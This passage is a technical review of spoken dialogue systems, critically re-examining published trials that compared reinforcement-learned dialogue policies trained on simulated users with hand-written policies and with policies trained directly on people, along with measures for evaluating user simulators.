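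Rieser and Lemon summarised the trial by writing that the learned policy gained almost 18 times more reward with people. The figure seems to be the difference between the two rewards divided by the learned policy's reward, (37.6 + 628.2) / 37.6 = 17.7. A ratio like this means little when one value is negative, because it depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 700 points to the reward for every dialogue would leave the policies in the same order and the same 665.8 points apart, but the rewards would then be 737.6 and 71.8, a ratio of about 10. (The paper also claims 50 times more reward in simulation, where the same calculation gives 41.)

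The difference of 665.8 points is hard to interpret. The learned policy used 0.79 fewer turns per dialogue, which accounts for only 16 points. Almost all the rest comes from long lists. In one dialogue with a real user, the imitation policy showed 175 items and received a reward of −6,577. On the curve, the list's quality was about −758, although the curve was based on ratings from a five-point scale. The published standard deviation of 178.6 for the imitation policy can't be right, since one score that low among 102 would raise it above 500.

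A designer might well have limited the screen to 15 items without any learning, and that limit would have removed most of the difference in reward. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about the reward function than about the simulated user. The ratings are better evidence that people benefited, because they don't depend on the reward function.

### Equal scores and shorter dialogues

Rieser and Lemon found no significant difference between the learned policy's results in simulation and with real users, and concluded that it transferred well. But this does not prove that the average rewards were equal. The published averages differ by 6.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −6 to 19 if all the dialogues were independent. Even if the simulator had overstated the reward by half of what the policy earned with people, the trial would not reliably have detected it.

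The published figures suggest a real difference in dialogue length between simulation and real use. The learned policy averaged 5.90 turns in simulation and 5.07 with people, a gap of 2.7 standard errors by an ordinary two-sample calculation. Rieser and Lemon used a paired test, although simulated dialogues have no natural pairing with real ones.

Dialogues with the imitation policy shortened far more, from 8.42 turns to 5.86. In 2008, Rieser and Lemon attributed this to people adapting to a poor policy, for example by changing the topic, which the simulated users did not do. They later explained more specifically that people tended to begin with the most informative detail on their task sheet, such as the song title, whereas the simulated user had a default order and mostly supplied what the system asked for. The simulated user's behavior slowed the imitation policy more because that policy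 asked more questions before presenting anything.

The simulated user was therefore too unhelpful, the opposite of the fault that Schatzmann and colleagues suspected in 2005. It penalised the two policies unequally, which inflated the learned policy's advantage. The learned policy saved 2.52 turns per dialogue in simulation, about three times what it saved with people. It still did better than the other policy with people, but a smaller real advantage could have disappeared or reversed.

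### TownInfo and the cost of skipping a question

Lemon and colleagues tested their policy in TownInfo, a spoken system that helped people find a hotel, bar or restaurant. Eighteen people each carried out ten tasks, five with the learned policy and five with a hand-written one, for 180 dialogues in all. Everything else in the system stayed the same, and half the people used the learned policy first. After each dialogue, each person wrote down the name of the place the system had offered and ticked whether it matched what they were looking for.

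| | Hand-written policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived task completion | 67.6% | 81.8% |
| System turns | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| User preference (out of 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| Reward | 60.5 | 74.9 |

People completed significantly more tasks in significantly fewer turns, and the difference in reward was also significant, but the difference in preference was not.

The published rewards do not match the other rows of the table, which give 52.7 and 70.2 at 100 points for completion and −1 per turn. They would match if the researchers penalized each policy for only about 7 turns per call, perhaps because they counted only the turns spent filling slots, as Frampton later did with the same system. In that case, most of the 3.3-turn saving came from outside the part of the call that the learned policy controlled.

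This policy was trained on the Communicator corpus of flight bookings, not with a simulated user. The training method combined imitation of the recorded systems with reinforcement learning. According to Frampton, the reinforcement learning improved the policy by only about 1 per cent. To use it in TownInfo, Lemon and colleagues mapped the slots to the new domain, so that a request for the destination city became a request for the type of food. Simulated users were used only in an earlier evaluation, in which the policy scored 37 per cent more reward than the best Communicator system.

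Lemon and colleagues considered this consistent with the gain of 23.8 per cent among people. The two results agree in direction, but the earlier figure came from a different task and a comparison with a different hand-written system. The trial is some evidence that a good score with simulated users predicts success with people, but it provides no evidence about training on simulated users.

The policy's success also depended on a small database. If the policy had trouble filling a slot, it could leave the slot empty and go on, while the hand-written policy kept returning to it. TownInfo contained only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so after a skipped question the caller would, at worst, have to listen to all six options. A caller who heard a suitable place among them could still mark the task as successful. The policy was trained for flight booking, where a search without a destination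 would return too many flights to read out. Lemon and colleagues noted this limitation and planned to study the effect of database size.

### Policies trained on n-gram users

Frampton used TownInfo to test two of the policies he had trained on n-gram simulated users. One used only the slots' status to choose its actions, and the other also used the last user and system acts. The third policy was hand-written and confirmed every slot before it searched the database. Eleven people carried out five tasks with each policy, in rotating order, which gave 165 dialogues.

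| Policy | Turns, simulated | Turns, people | Tasks that people thought completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | – | 8.46 | 45 of 55 |
| Learned, slot status only | 9.68 | 8.98 | 45 of 55 |
| Learned, with last two acts | 8.11 | 7.95 | 50 of 55 |

With real users, the two learned policies ranked in the same order and took roughly as many turns as they had in simulation. No simulated dialogue failed, since each ended with all slots confirmed, but people reported failure in 9 to 18 per cent of tasks.

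The policy whose state recorded only the slots' status is a rare published case of a simulator-trained policy that did no better than a hand-written one, completing the same number of tasks and taking slightly longer. The policy with the fuller state had trained on the same kind of simulated user, so the difference between the two came from the state, not the simulator. Its advantage in task completion was significant at the 5 per cent level but amounted to five dialogues. The subjective ratings did not differ significantly.

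Frampton watched the dialogues and saw that people became frustrated when the system repeated a question, and their exaggerated or angry speech was harder for the system to recognise. Some gave up, and others deliberately named a value they did not want because they thought the system would understand it. One person looking for a place to eat quit after the system asked "do you want something central?" four times.

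The simulated n-gram users had none of these reactions. In simulation, changing the subject after a failed question only saved turns, but with people it also kept the recogniser working and the caller on the line. The simulator therefore favoured the right policy but captured only part of its benefit.

Frampton also compared his better policy with the one that Lemon and colleagues had tested. His had a higher completion rate (90.9 per cent against 81.8) and took fewer turns over the whole dialogue (9.65 against 11.6). The two trials involved different people, and he did not have the individual scores needed for a significance test.

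Frampton's hand-written policy completed 81.8 per cent of tasks and the earlier hand-written policy 67.6 per cent, in the same system and with the same kind of questionnaire. This difference is as large as the gain that Lemon and colleagues reported for their learned policy. Some of it may be due to the participants, but it suggests that a somewhat different hand-written policy could have matched the learned one.

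### Learning only part of the behaviour

Two trials restricted what the program could learn. In *Evaluation of a hierarchical reinforcement learning spoken dialogue system* (2010), Cuayáhuitl, Renals and colleagues divided travel planning into smaller dialogues, each with its own policy. They used a semi-Markov decision process, in which a single action, such as completing one of these dialogues, can take several turns. They trained the policies in simulation, and 32 people then compared a hand-coded system, a fully learned one and a "semi-learnt" one that combined hand-coded and learned behaviour.

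The semi-learnt system, which combined hand-written restrictions with learning, performed best overall. Cuayáhuitl's thesis, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, presents this combination as one of its main contributions. The restrictions may have excluded actions that only the simulated user rewarded, as a rule against bare confirmations would have done in the 2005 experiment. They also left less to learn, so the semi-learnt policy may have come closer to the optimum in the same training time. The ranking alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

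In *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Janarthanam and Lemon (2010) used fixed rules for all dialogue decisions and had the system learn only which words to use. The system explained how to set up a home broadband connection. It could refer to a part by its technical name, such as "broadband filter", or describe it as a "small white box". A technical name saves words with an expert but confuses a novice, although the system can also learn something about the user from that confusion.

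The simulated user was based on 12 dialogues, six with a system that always used technical names and six with one that always used descriptions. It began each dialogue as a novice, an expert or something in between, and this affected which names it asked about. The reward was the share of expressions that suited the user's initial knowledge. After about 5,000 simulated dialogues, the policy had learned to try a few technical names early and to infer from the user's reactions which others the user would know.

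The comparison policy handled each part separately, using its technical name first and switching to a description if the user didn't understand the name. In the trial, 17 students used this policy and 19 used the learned one, while a hidden person converted their speech into dialogue acts.

The learned policy chose a suitable expression 84.7 per cent of the time, against 63.9 per cent for the other policy. Users made 99.8 per cent of the connections correctly with the learned policy and 84.7 per cent with the other, and they finished sooner with the learned policy. A test beforehand had shown that both groups knew about the same number of technical terms. A corpus of 12 dialogues was thus enough to train a useful policy, probably because the decision depended on one stable trait of the user, which the simulator represented.

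User ratings differed significantly on only one of eight questions, how easy it was to identify the parts. If there were no real difference and the questions were independent, at least one would still show a significant difference by chance about a third of the time. Janarthanam and Lemon suspected that people need to try both policies to notice a difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because people tried both policies in TownInfo and still rated them alike.

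### The Cambridge trials

The Cambridge group tested closely related systems several times. Its Hidden Information State system tracked probabilities for the user's possible goals, grouping those that the conversation had not yet distinguished. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues trained a policy for it on their agenda-based simulator, whose parameters they had set by hand without any data from the task. In a trial with 40 people, the system completed more than 90 per cent of tasks, which shows that hand-set parameters could be good enough for training. The completion rate alone does not show whether a hand-written policy would have done worse.

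Gašić and colleagues tested a simulator-trained system with 36 people and background noise. It did significantly better than a system that kept a single dialogue state. This result supports the complete design, including its use of several recognition hypotheses. It does not show how much training on the simulated user contributed, because the two systems also represented the conversation differently.

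Thomson and Young (2010) came closer to isolating the effect of the learned policy in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*. Their system, BUDS, represented the dialogue as a network of related variables and updated their probabilities after each turn. They compared learned and hand-written policies that used these updates. In simulation, the learned policy beat all the others. With people, the systems that updated beliefs again outperformed those with a conventional state, but the learned policy was only competitive and was not shown to be the best.

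The benefit of tracking uncertainty carried over to real users more clearly than the benefit of learning the policy. The trial may have been too small to detect a real advantage from learning, so we can't conclude that the simulator ranked the policies wrongly.

### Recruited subjects and live callers

Nearly all the people in these trials were recruited subjects with set tasks. This helps when comparing policies, because everyone has the same goals and the researchers know what counts as success. But it also makes the subjects more like simulated users, because both are given a complete goal at the start and the subjects have little reason to change it. The people who began by giving the music player the most specific detail had read that detail on a task sheet. A driver who only half remembered a song might have needed the questions that the learned policy left out.

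In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared recruited subjects with ordinary callers to Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. The recruited subjects talked more and spoke faster, while the ordinary callers interrupted the system more often and asked for more help. The structure of the dialogues did not differ.

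These differences could change which policy is better. Interruptions are a problem for a policy with long prompts, and a policy that learned from simulated users who never needed help will handle frequent requests for it poorly. The similar structure is more reassuring for simulators that work only with dialogue acts, since most of the differences are in how and when people speak.

Let's Go also provided the task for the Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010, in which four teams built systems for the same service. Recruited users tried all four, and the three most stable systems then answered calls from the public. Black, Burger and colleagues (2011) reported in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* that a system with a relatively high completion rate in the controlled test did not always have a relatively high one with live callers. The ranking of systems could therefore change between recruited users and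 the public, even though both groups were real people.

The systems in the challenge differed in their policies, recognisers and most other components, so the result does not measure a sim-to-real gap for learned policies. It does mean that success in a laboratory trial does not establish how well a policy will perform in service. The trials of the music player, TownInfo and the broadband system were all laboratory trials.

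### Weak baselines and missing failures

A learned policy can win simply because the baseline is poor. The music player baseline, an imitation policy, chose at random when to present results and could put hundreds of songs on the screen. The broadband baseline used the technical name first for every part, no matter how many such names the user had already failed to understand. Janarthanam and Lemon had chosen it because it did best of several simple policies in simulation, and they acknowledged that an expert might have written a better one.

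Lemon and colleagues likewise conceded that designers could add the learned policy's successful behaviours to a hand-written one, but argued that learning had revealed those behaviours. This is a fair defence of learning as a way to find ideas, though it is a weaker claim than that learned policies outperform the best hand-written ones.

Most of the competing policies had also not been tuned to the reward used to compare them, an objection Paek raised in 2006. This objection applies less to completion rates and ratings, because any designer would want them to be high.

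Unpublished failures could distort the record further. The TownInfo trial had 90 dialogues per policy, and at completion rates of around 75 per cent, a difference had to reach about 13 percentage points to be significant. If the true gain of such policies were 5 points, most trials of this size would find no significant difference, and the gain measured in the others would be at least two and a half times the true one. Nobody knows how many trials went unreported. Almost all the published trials come from two research groups, and Lemon co-wrote or supervised all the Edinburgh work described here.

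Policies were also selected before any trial began. Rieser and Lemon recommend testing policies with people once they are "good enough" in simulation. This is sensible, since trials are expensive and bad policies waste people's time. But a policy that simulated users undervalue never reaches real users, so the trials can only reveal cases where simulation overrated a policy.

### What each trial can measure

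None of these trials included a policy trained on people, so none can measure how much performance was lost by training on a simulator instead. The last column of the table shows what each trial can measure.

| Trial | Training source | People and dialogues | Compared with | Result in simulation | Result with people | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TownInfo, 2006 | Communicator corpus, no simulator | 18 people, 180 dialogues | Hand-written policy | 37% above the best Communicator system | Completion 81.8% against 67.6% | Only whether the direction agrees, since task and competitor changed |
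| Hidden Information State, 2007 | Hand-set agenda-based simulator | 40 people | – | – | Completion above 90% | Level gap, given the same score in simulation |
| Music player, 2008 | Cluster-based simulator from Wizard-of-Oz data | 17 people, 204 dialogues | Imitation of the average wizard | Reward 44.1 against −1,741.3 | Reward 37.6 against −628.2 | Level gap and ranking error |
| TownInfo, Frampton's policies, 2008 | n-gram simulators | 11 people, 165 dialogues | Hand-written policy and a learned policy with a simpler state | 8.11 turns against 9.68 for the simpler state | 7.95 turns against 8.98 for the simpler state | Ranking error between the learned policies, approximate level gap in turns |
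| Hidden Information State in noise, 2008 | Agenda-based simulator with rising noise | 36 people, 432 dialogues | System with a single dialogue state | Better use of alternative recognition results | Significantly better | Ranking error between whole designs |
| BUDS, 2010 | Simulated users | – | Hand-written policies and conventional states | Learned policy best | Learned policy competitive, lead uncertain | Ranking error |
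| Travel planning, 2010 | Simulated users | 32 people | Hand-coded and fully learned systems | – | Semi-learnt system best | Ranking error, given simulated scores for all three |
| Broadband set-up, 2010 | Simulator from 12 dialogues | 36 people, 36 dialogues | Policy that adapts to one part at a time | Learned policy more accurate | Accuracy 84.7% against 63.9% | Ranking error |

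## Comparing with policies trained directly on people

A policy trained in simulation can beat a hand-written policy and still be worse than one trained on people. To measure this difference, researchers have to train a policy on people as well and test both with real users.

### NJFun: little to learn and few calls

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy directly on people by limiting what it had to learn. Their telephone system, NJFun, asked callers for an activity, a place and a time of day, then suggested things to do in New Jersey. The designers fixed every decision they thought obvious. The program learned only how freely to let the caller answer each question and whether to confirm the answer. Seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and the number of attempts so far, gave 62 states, 42 of which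 offered a choice between two actions. These choices allow 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, policies, but the program had to estimate only 84 values to choose among them.

For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a system that picked at random whenever it had a choice. The designers had worded the prompts so that any sequence would make sense to a caller. A call earned 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting, computed the best policy, and had 21 other employees test it in 124 calls.

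Callers completed 52 per cent of tasks during training and 64 per cent with the learned policy (p = 0.059). A looser measure that gave credit for partly correct searches improved significantly (p = 0.029). None of the five user ratings changed significantly.

Everyone did the same six tasks in the same order, and Singh and colleagues counted callers as novices for the first two and as experts for the other four. Between training and test calls, experts' completion rate rose from 46 to 69 per cent (highly significant), while novices' fell from 66 to 55 per cent (not significant). The researchers suggest that the policy suits experienced users because most of its training calls came from them. But the policy was fixed during testing, so callers could learn how the system behaved, whereas its behaviour kept changing during training. This could also explain the pattern, because the benefit would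 grow from one task to the next.

The baseline was the randomly acting training system, which no designer would deploy. To compare the learned policy with ordinary hand-written ones, Singh and colleagues looked for training calls in which every random choice happened to match a given policy. Ten of the twelve calls that matched the learned policy succeeded, compared with seven of the eleven that matched a policy of always asking open questions and always confirming.

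Those seven out of eleven are 64 per cent, the same rate the learned policy achieved in its own test. The model estimated from the training calls had predicted about 77 per cent for that policy. This prediction was likely to be too high because the program had used the same model to select the policy, and policies selected in simulation have the same problem. Training on people therefore does not remove selection bias, especially with only 311 calls. The NJFun experiment included no simulator-trained policy, so it cannot show how much performance is lost by training on a simulator instead of people.

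### How Gaussian processes reduced the number of calls

Q-learning with a table stores a separate number for each state and action, so experience in one state does not directly change the estimates for similar states. A Gaussian process makes use of the similarity. It treats every value Q(b, a) as uncertain, with a normal distribution whose mean is 0 before the first call. A function called the kernel specifies how strongly any two values are related. For the continuous features of the belief state, Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, used

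k((b, a), (b′, a′)) = p² exp(−‖b − b′‖² / 2ℓ²) if a = a′, and 0 otherwise.

Here ‖b − b′‖ is the distance between two belief states, p is the standard deviation of each value before training, and ℓ determines how quickly the relation weakens with distance. They set p = 4 and ℓ = 5. Experience with one action does not directly affect the estimates for another.

Since Q(b, a) is the expected sum of the remaining rewards, the reward for a turn is evidence about the difference between two successive values:

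r = Q(b, a) − γQ(b′, a′) + noise.

On the last turn there is no next value, so the reward is a noisy observation of Q(b, a) itself. If this is the only observation so far, the estimate for the same action in another belief state b* becomes

mean = k* r / (p² + σ²), variance = p² − k*² / (p² + σ²),

where k* is the kernel value for b and b*, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which they set to 25.

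Suppose a first, one-turn call succeeds and receives a reward of 20 − 1 = 19. In the same belief state, the estimated value of the action rises from 0 to 7.4 and its standard deviation falls from 4 to 3.1. In a belief state at a distance of 5, the estimate rises to 4.5 and the standard deviation falls to 3.7. At a distance of 15, both barely change. The learning algorithm, GP-Sarsa, does the same calculation for the rewards from all the calls together.

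The standard deviations also guide exploration. In each turn, the program draws a random number from the distribution of each action's value and takes the action with the highest number. If one action has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, the program tries the second about a quarter of the time. It would almost never try an action with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. This matters with real callers, because purely random exploration would keep trying actions that the program's estimates already strongly suggest are bad.

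*Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2010) showed in simulation that the Gaussian-process method learned faster than an older algorithm on a tourist-information task, although both eventually reached the same performance. On a larger system, Gašić and Young needed 10,000 simulated dialogues to match the performance a conventional gradient method reached with 100,000.

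### The first comparison, 2011

The Cambridge group then trained a policy from scratch on people. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011), in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Over 24 days they made 2,960 calls to the Hidden Information State system, looking for restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. At the end of each call they pressed 1 if they thought they had completed the assigned task and 0 if not. The policy gained 20 points for a 1 and lost one point for each turn.

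After 680 calls, the success rate of the policy trained on people did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained on the simulated user and tried by people in 466 separate calls. The speech recogniser got 22.9 per cent of words wrong with the policy trained on people, against 20.9 per cent with the other. Gašić and colleagues suggested that training on people had brought no improvement because the simulator, which had taken several person-years to build, already behaved much like real users.

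The experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in success rate from training on a simulator instead of on people. The researchers calculated the success rate of the policy trained on people from its last 400 calls, while it was still learning and exploring. Even if all the calls were independent, samples of this size could reliably show only differences of more than about 7 percentage points.

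The system also left little room for a difference between policies trained on people and those trained on a simulator. The policy chose among eleven actions using four features: the probabilities of the two most likely dialogue states, the share of the database that matched, and the type of the last user act. If real and simulated callers differ in ways these features do not capture, a policy trained on people cannot adapt to them.

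### The second comparison, 2013

In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with BUDS, whose policy used 129 features and 16 actions. Callers, again from Mechanical Turk, looked for restaurants in Cambridge. Some tasks required finding a second restaurant or had no solution until the caller changed a constraint.

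They attributed the unstable learning in 2011 to inconsistent ratings, so this time they trained the policy only on calls in which the caller's rating agreed with an automatic check of whether the system had provided what the task required. Of 1,274 training calls, 1,081 passed this filter. For the final test, they ran the policy trained on 1,000 dialogues on new calls. The table compares this policy with four simulator-trained policies, including two that Gašić and Young trained with the gradient method. Success is the caller's own rating, and the ± figures are one standard error.

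| Trained on | Method | Training dialogues | Test calls | Success (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Gradient | 10,000 | 402 | 87.3 ± 1.7 | 8.9 ± 0.4 |
| Simulator | Gradient | 100,000 | 415 | 91.8 ± 1.3 | 11.9 ± 0.3 |
| Simulator | Gaussian process | 10,000 | 400 | 93.5 ± 1.2 | 12.5 ± 0.3 |
| Simulator | Gaussian process | 100,000 | 397 | 91.2 ± 1.4 | 11.6 ± 0.4 |
| People | Gaussian process | 1,000 | 410 | 96.8 ± 0.9 | 13.4 ± 0.3 |

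The policy trained directly on people outperformed the best simulator-trained policy by 3.3 percentage points of success (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 6.2) and 0.9 points of reward (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 1.7). It outperformed the Gaussian process policy with 100,000 training dialogues by 5.6 percentage points of success and 1.8 points of reward. These differences are direct estimates of the performance lost by training on a simulator instead of on people.

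The smaller estimate is barely significant, and the intervals assume that all calls were independent. If each person made four calls and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the interval for success would run from −0.4 to 7.0 percentage points, though the larger estimate would remain significant. The loss is smaller than the differences among the simulator-trained policies, whose success rates ranged from 87.3 to 93.5 per cent depending on the learning method and the amount of training.

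The Gaussian process policy did slightly worse with people after ten times as much simulated training. Gašić and colleagues suspected over-fitting to the simulator, and Gašić and Young wrote that the policy may have exploited traits of the simulated user that real people lack. The evidence for such simulator exploitation is weak, because the difference in reward is 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.5, which is not significant, and neither paper identifies an action that would explain it.

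### How alike the policies and their users were

The difference measures the effect of the training users only if everything else is the same. The Gaussian process policies in the 2013 comparison shared their features, actions, kernel, learning algorithm and scale of reward. The policy trained on people scored higher than the better of its two simulator-trained counterparts despite having a tenth as much training. The 2011 comparison used a simulator-trained policy from earlier work, so the learning method may have differed too.

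In 2013, success was defined slightly differently in the two kinds of training. The simulator awarded 20 points when the system had met the simulated user's goal. With people, the caller also had to agree that the system had succeeded, and the program discarded the call if they did not. Some of the gain could therefore have come from removing confusing calls from the training data.

The speech recognition errors may also have differed between the two kinds of training. Simulated training used an error model that left the correct interpretation off the recogniser's list 15 per cent of the time, a rate the researchers considered typical of real data. The policy trained on people learned from the recogniser's actual errors, including any tendency to repeat a mistake with the same caller. A better error model might have recovered some of the performance lost by training in simulation, even if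 the simulated user behaved the same way.

When people tested the simulator-trained policies, the recogniser got 19 per cent of words wrong. Neither paper gives a figure for the policy trained on people. In the 2011 study, the rate varied between 21 and 25 per cent from one set of calls to another, so recognition may not have been equally good for all the 2013 policies. The researchers also do not report assigning callers to policies at random, which would have evened out such differences.

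Training and test callers came from the same website and carried out the same kind of set task. NJFun was tested on different people from those it was trained on, but the 2013 paper does not mention any such separation. The policy trained on people therefore had an advantage, because its training callers came from the population that later judged it. With live callers, its lead might have been smaller or larger.

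Finally, only one policy was trained on people. Gašić and Young warn that a lucky choice of early actions can lead to very good performance, so they averaged ten training runs in most of their simulated experiments. The standard errors in the table do not include this variation between training runs.

### User ratings as a target for exploitation

Training on people removes the risk that a policy will exploit a simulated user's faults, but the policy can still exploit how people judge success. In the 2011 study, Gašić and colleagues compared callers' ratings with an automatic check of whether the system had provided everything the task required.

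| | Random policy | Policy learning from people | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Calls rated successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete tasks rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The better the policy, the more often callers approved of a call that had not completed the task. The researchers' explanation is that failure is obvious when a system behaves irrationally but hard to notice when it behaves sensibly. The simulator-trained policy had never learned from ratings, so its 68 per cent can't have come from exploiting them. Some of these callers were also right to be satisfied, because they had forgotten to ask for part of what the task required and the system had answered everything they did ask. A policy therefore had an opportunity to gain from callers' mistakes, but the figures don't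 show that one did.

As training continued, performance rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls, and from around call 1,500 the ratings no longer followed the automatic measures. Unreliable ratings could be the cause, but so could recognition errors, which had also become more frequent by then. In simulation, though, false success signals in 30 per cent of dialogues harmed learning far more than errors in up to half of the user's input.

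The filter introduced in 2013 helps with random mistakes but not with failures that callers don't notice. In an invented example, two policies each complete 70 of 100 tasks, and callers correctly approve of all 70. They notice 24 of the 30 failures with policy A, but only 9 with policy B, which glosses over missing details.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 70% | 70% |
| Calls rated successful | 76% | 91% |
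| Success rate among calls that pass the filter | 74% | 89% |

The filter discards the unnoticed failures because the rating and the automatic check disagree about them. Policy B then has few failures left in the training data and looks 15 points better than policy A, just as it does with unfiltered ratings. A program that learned from the automatic check alone would rate the two policies equally, but it would penalize the system whenever a caller forgot to ask for something.

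### Estimating success

The automatic check also requires the caller's goal, which is unavailable with live callers. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, therefore trained a neural network to estimate success from the dialogue itself. For each turn, the network receives the user's most likely act, the system's belief state, the system's action and the turn number. At the end of the call, it outputs a probability of success, and the policy receives 20 points if this is above one half.

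They trained the network on dialogues with an agenda-based simulated user whose goal is known. They argued that because this user always asks for everything in its goal, the network should learn to recognise whether a system has supplied what the caller requested. After training on 18,000 dialogues, it classified more than 93 per cent of new simulated dialogues correctly.

The researchers then trained three policies on people from Mechanical Turk, with 500 calls each, using the network's judgements as the reward. They trained three more with the 2013 filter, which discarded so many calls that about 850 were needed to obtain 500. In 600 test calls, people rated 89.5 ± 1.7 per cent of calls successful with the network's policies and 84.9 ± 2.2 per cent with the filter's. The difference is not significant, but the network's policies did at least as well, and training them did not require knowing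 the users' tasks.

With this approach, the reward still depends on the simulator. If real callers express a need in a way that the simulated user never does, the network's score is an extrapolation, and training may favour actions that the network scores too highly. The policy can still learn from real callers how they react to a question, but not whether the call was worthwhile.

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), Su, Gašić and colleagues removed this dependence by training the estimator on callers' ratings at the same time as the policy. Their system compresses each call into 64 numbers, and a Gaussian process uses them to estimate the probability that the caller would rate the call a success. After the first 50 calls, the system asks for a rating only if this probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. Otherwise it uses its own prediction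 as the reward.

They compared four sources of reward, again with three policies each. The table shows the percentage of calls during training that callers rated successful.

| Source of reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that agree with the automatic check | 85.0 ± 2.1 | – |
| Network trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0 ± 1.8 | – |
| All ratings | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
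| Estimator learned from ratings | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

The estimator significantly outperformed raw ratings in the later calls, and it needed only about 150 ratings per policy. Su and colleagues credit its allowance for noise, which limits the effect of a single careless rating. But most of its errors were failures that it counted as successes. In the 2,096 calls for which it relied on its own prediction, it recognised nearly all the successes but only 52 per cent of the 204 calls that callers rated as failures, so the policy received a full reward for the other 98 or so.

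The estimator is designed to predict callers' ratings, so it also offers no protection against failures that callers overlook. The test could not have revealed this problem, because the researchers compared the policies by the same kind of rating. Using that rating may also have disadvantaged the filtered policies, whose training placed some weight on actual completion.

### Starting in simulation and continuing with people

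One compromise is to train a policy in simulation until it is usable, then let it keep learning from real calls. Gašić and colleagues (2010) cited this possibility as a reason for choosing their type of algorithm, but their experiments used only simulation. Casanueva, Hain and colleagues (2015) report in *Knowledge transfer between speakers for personalised dialogue management* that Gaussian process methods had needed even fewer dialogues when they started from data gathered with other dialogue systems. This supports the idea of a head start, but it does not show how well a policy recovers from a simulator's errors.

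How quickly real calls correct errors learned in simulation depends on how uncertain the program's estimates are when those calls begin. Suppose simulated training puts an action's value at 12 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while its true value with people is 8 and single calls vary around that with a standard deviation of 5. If the next 100 real calls average 8, the combined estimate is still 10, so the program could keep choosing this action over one worth 9. If the developer raises the estimate's standard deviation to 3 before the first real call, the same 100 calls bring the estimate down to 8.1. The drawback is that the program explores more at the start, when callers would have benefited most from a well-trained policy.

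## Which simulator properties went with good results among real users

The 2013 study compared training on people with training on one simulated user. Another simulated user might have trained a better policy, so a developer with several available needs a way to choose among them before holding a trial. In *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, Pietquin and Hastie (2012) list thirteen ways of judging a simulator, and they say only two of these assess the trained policy. One is the correlation with recorded calls from the 2005 experiment. The other is to train a policy and test it with people, but simulation was meant to avoid such tests. Most of the others measure how closely the simulated user resembles recorded callers, on the assumption that a closer match produces better policies.

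### Predicting the next reply

One obvious test is whether the simulated user does what a caller did in the same situation. In their comparison of the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models, Schatzmann and colleagues held back a tenth of the Communicator dialogues. They gave the simulated user each recorded system turn, together with the conversation so far and the caller's inferred goal, and compared its reply with the real one:

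precision = 100 × correctly predicted acts / all acts in the simulated reply

recall = 100 × correctly predicted acts / all acts in the real reply

Suppose the caller gave a date and a time, and the simulated user gives a date, a destination and a "yes". One of the simulated user's three acts matches the caller's, so precision is 33 per cent. It produced one of the caller's two acts, so recall is 50 per cent. The F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), combines the two and is 40 per cent here.

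On the held-out dialogues, precision and recall were 18 and 22 per cent for the bigram model, 38 and 32 for the Levin model, and 40 and 33 for the Pietquin model. Their policies ranked in the same order in the 2005 experiment.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a simulated user is unrealistic, because callers in the same situation do different things. *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Georgila, Henderson and Lemon, 2006) gives an example in which 90 per cent of callers name their city of origin and 10 per cent ask for help. A simulated user with exactly these habits matches the caller in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. A less realistic one that always names the city scores higher, at 90 per cent, although a policy trained on it would never encounter a request for help.

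Pietquin and Hastie also object that precision and recall count any reply the recorded caller did not give as an error, even if another caller might well have given it. These measures therefore penalise a simulator for going beyond the corpus, which is the main reason for building one.

Perplexity deals better with the request for help. It depends on the probability p(xᵢ) that the model gave to each of the N things callers actually did:

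PP = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ))

If the model gives four recorded acts probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the average logarithm is −1.5 and the perplexity is 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely acts. A lower perplexity is better. In the example from Georgila and colleagues, the simulated user with the callers' habits has a perplexity of 1.4, and the one that never asks for help has an infinite perplexity. However, a few acts with very low probabilities can dominate the result. Changing the last of the four probabilities to 1/1,024 would raise the perplexity from 2.8 to 11.3.

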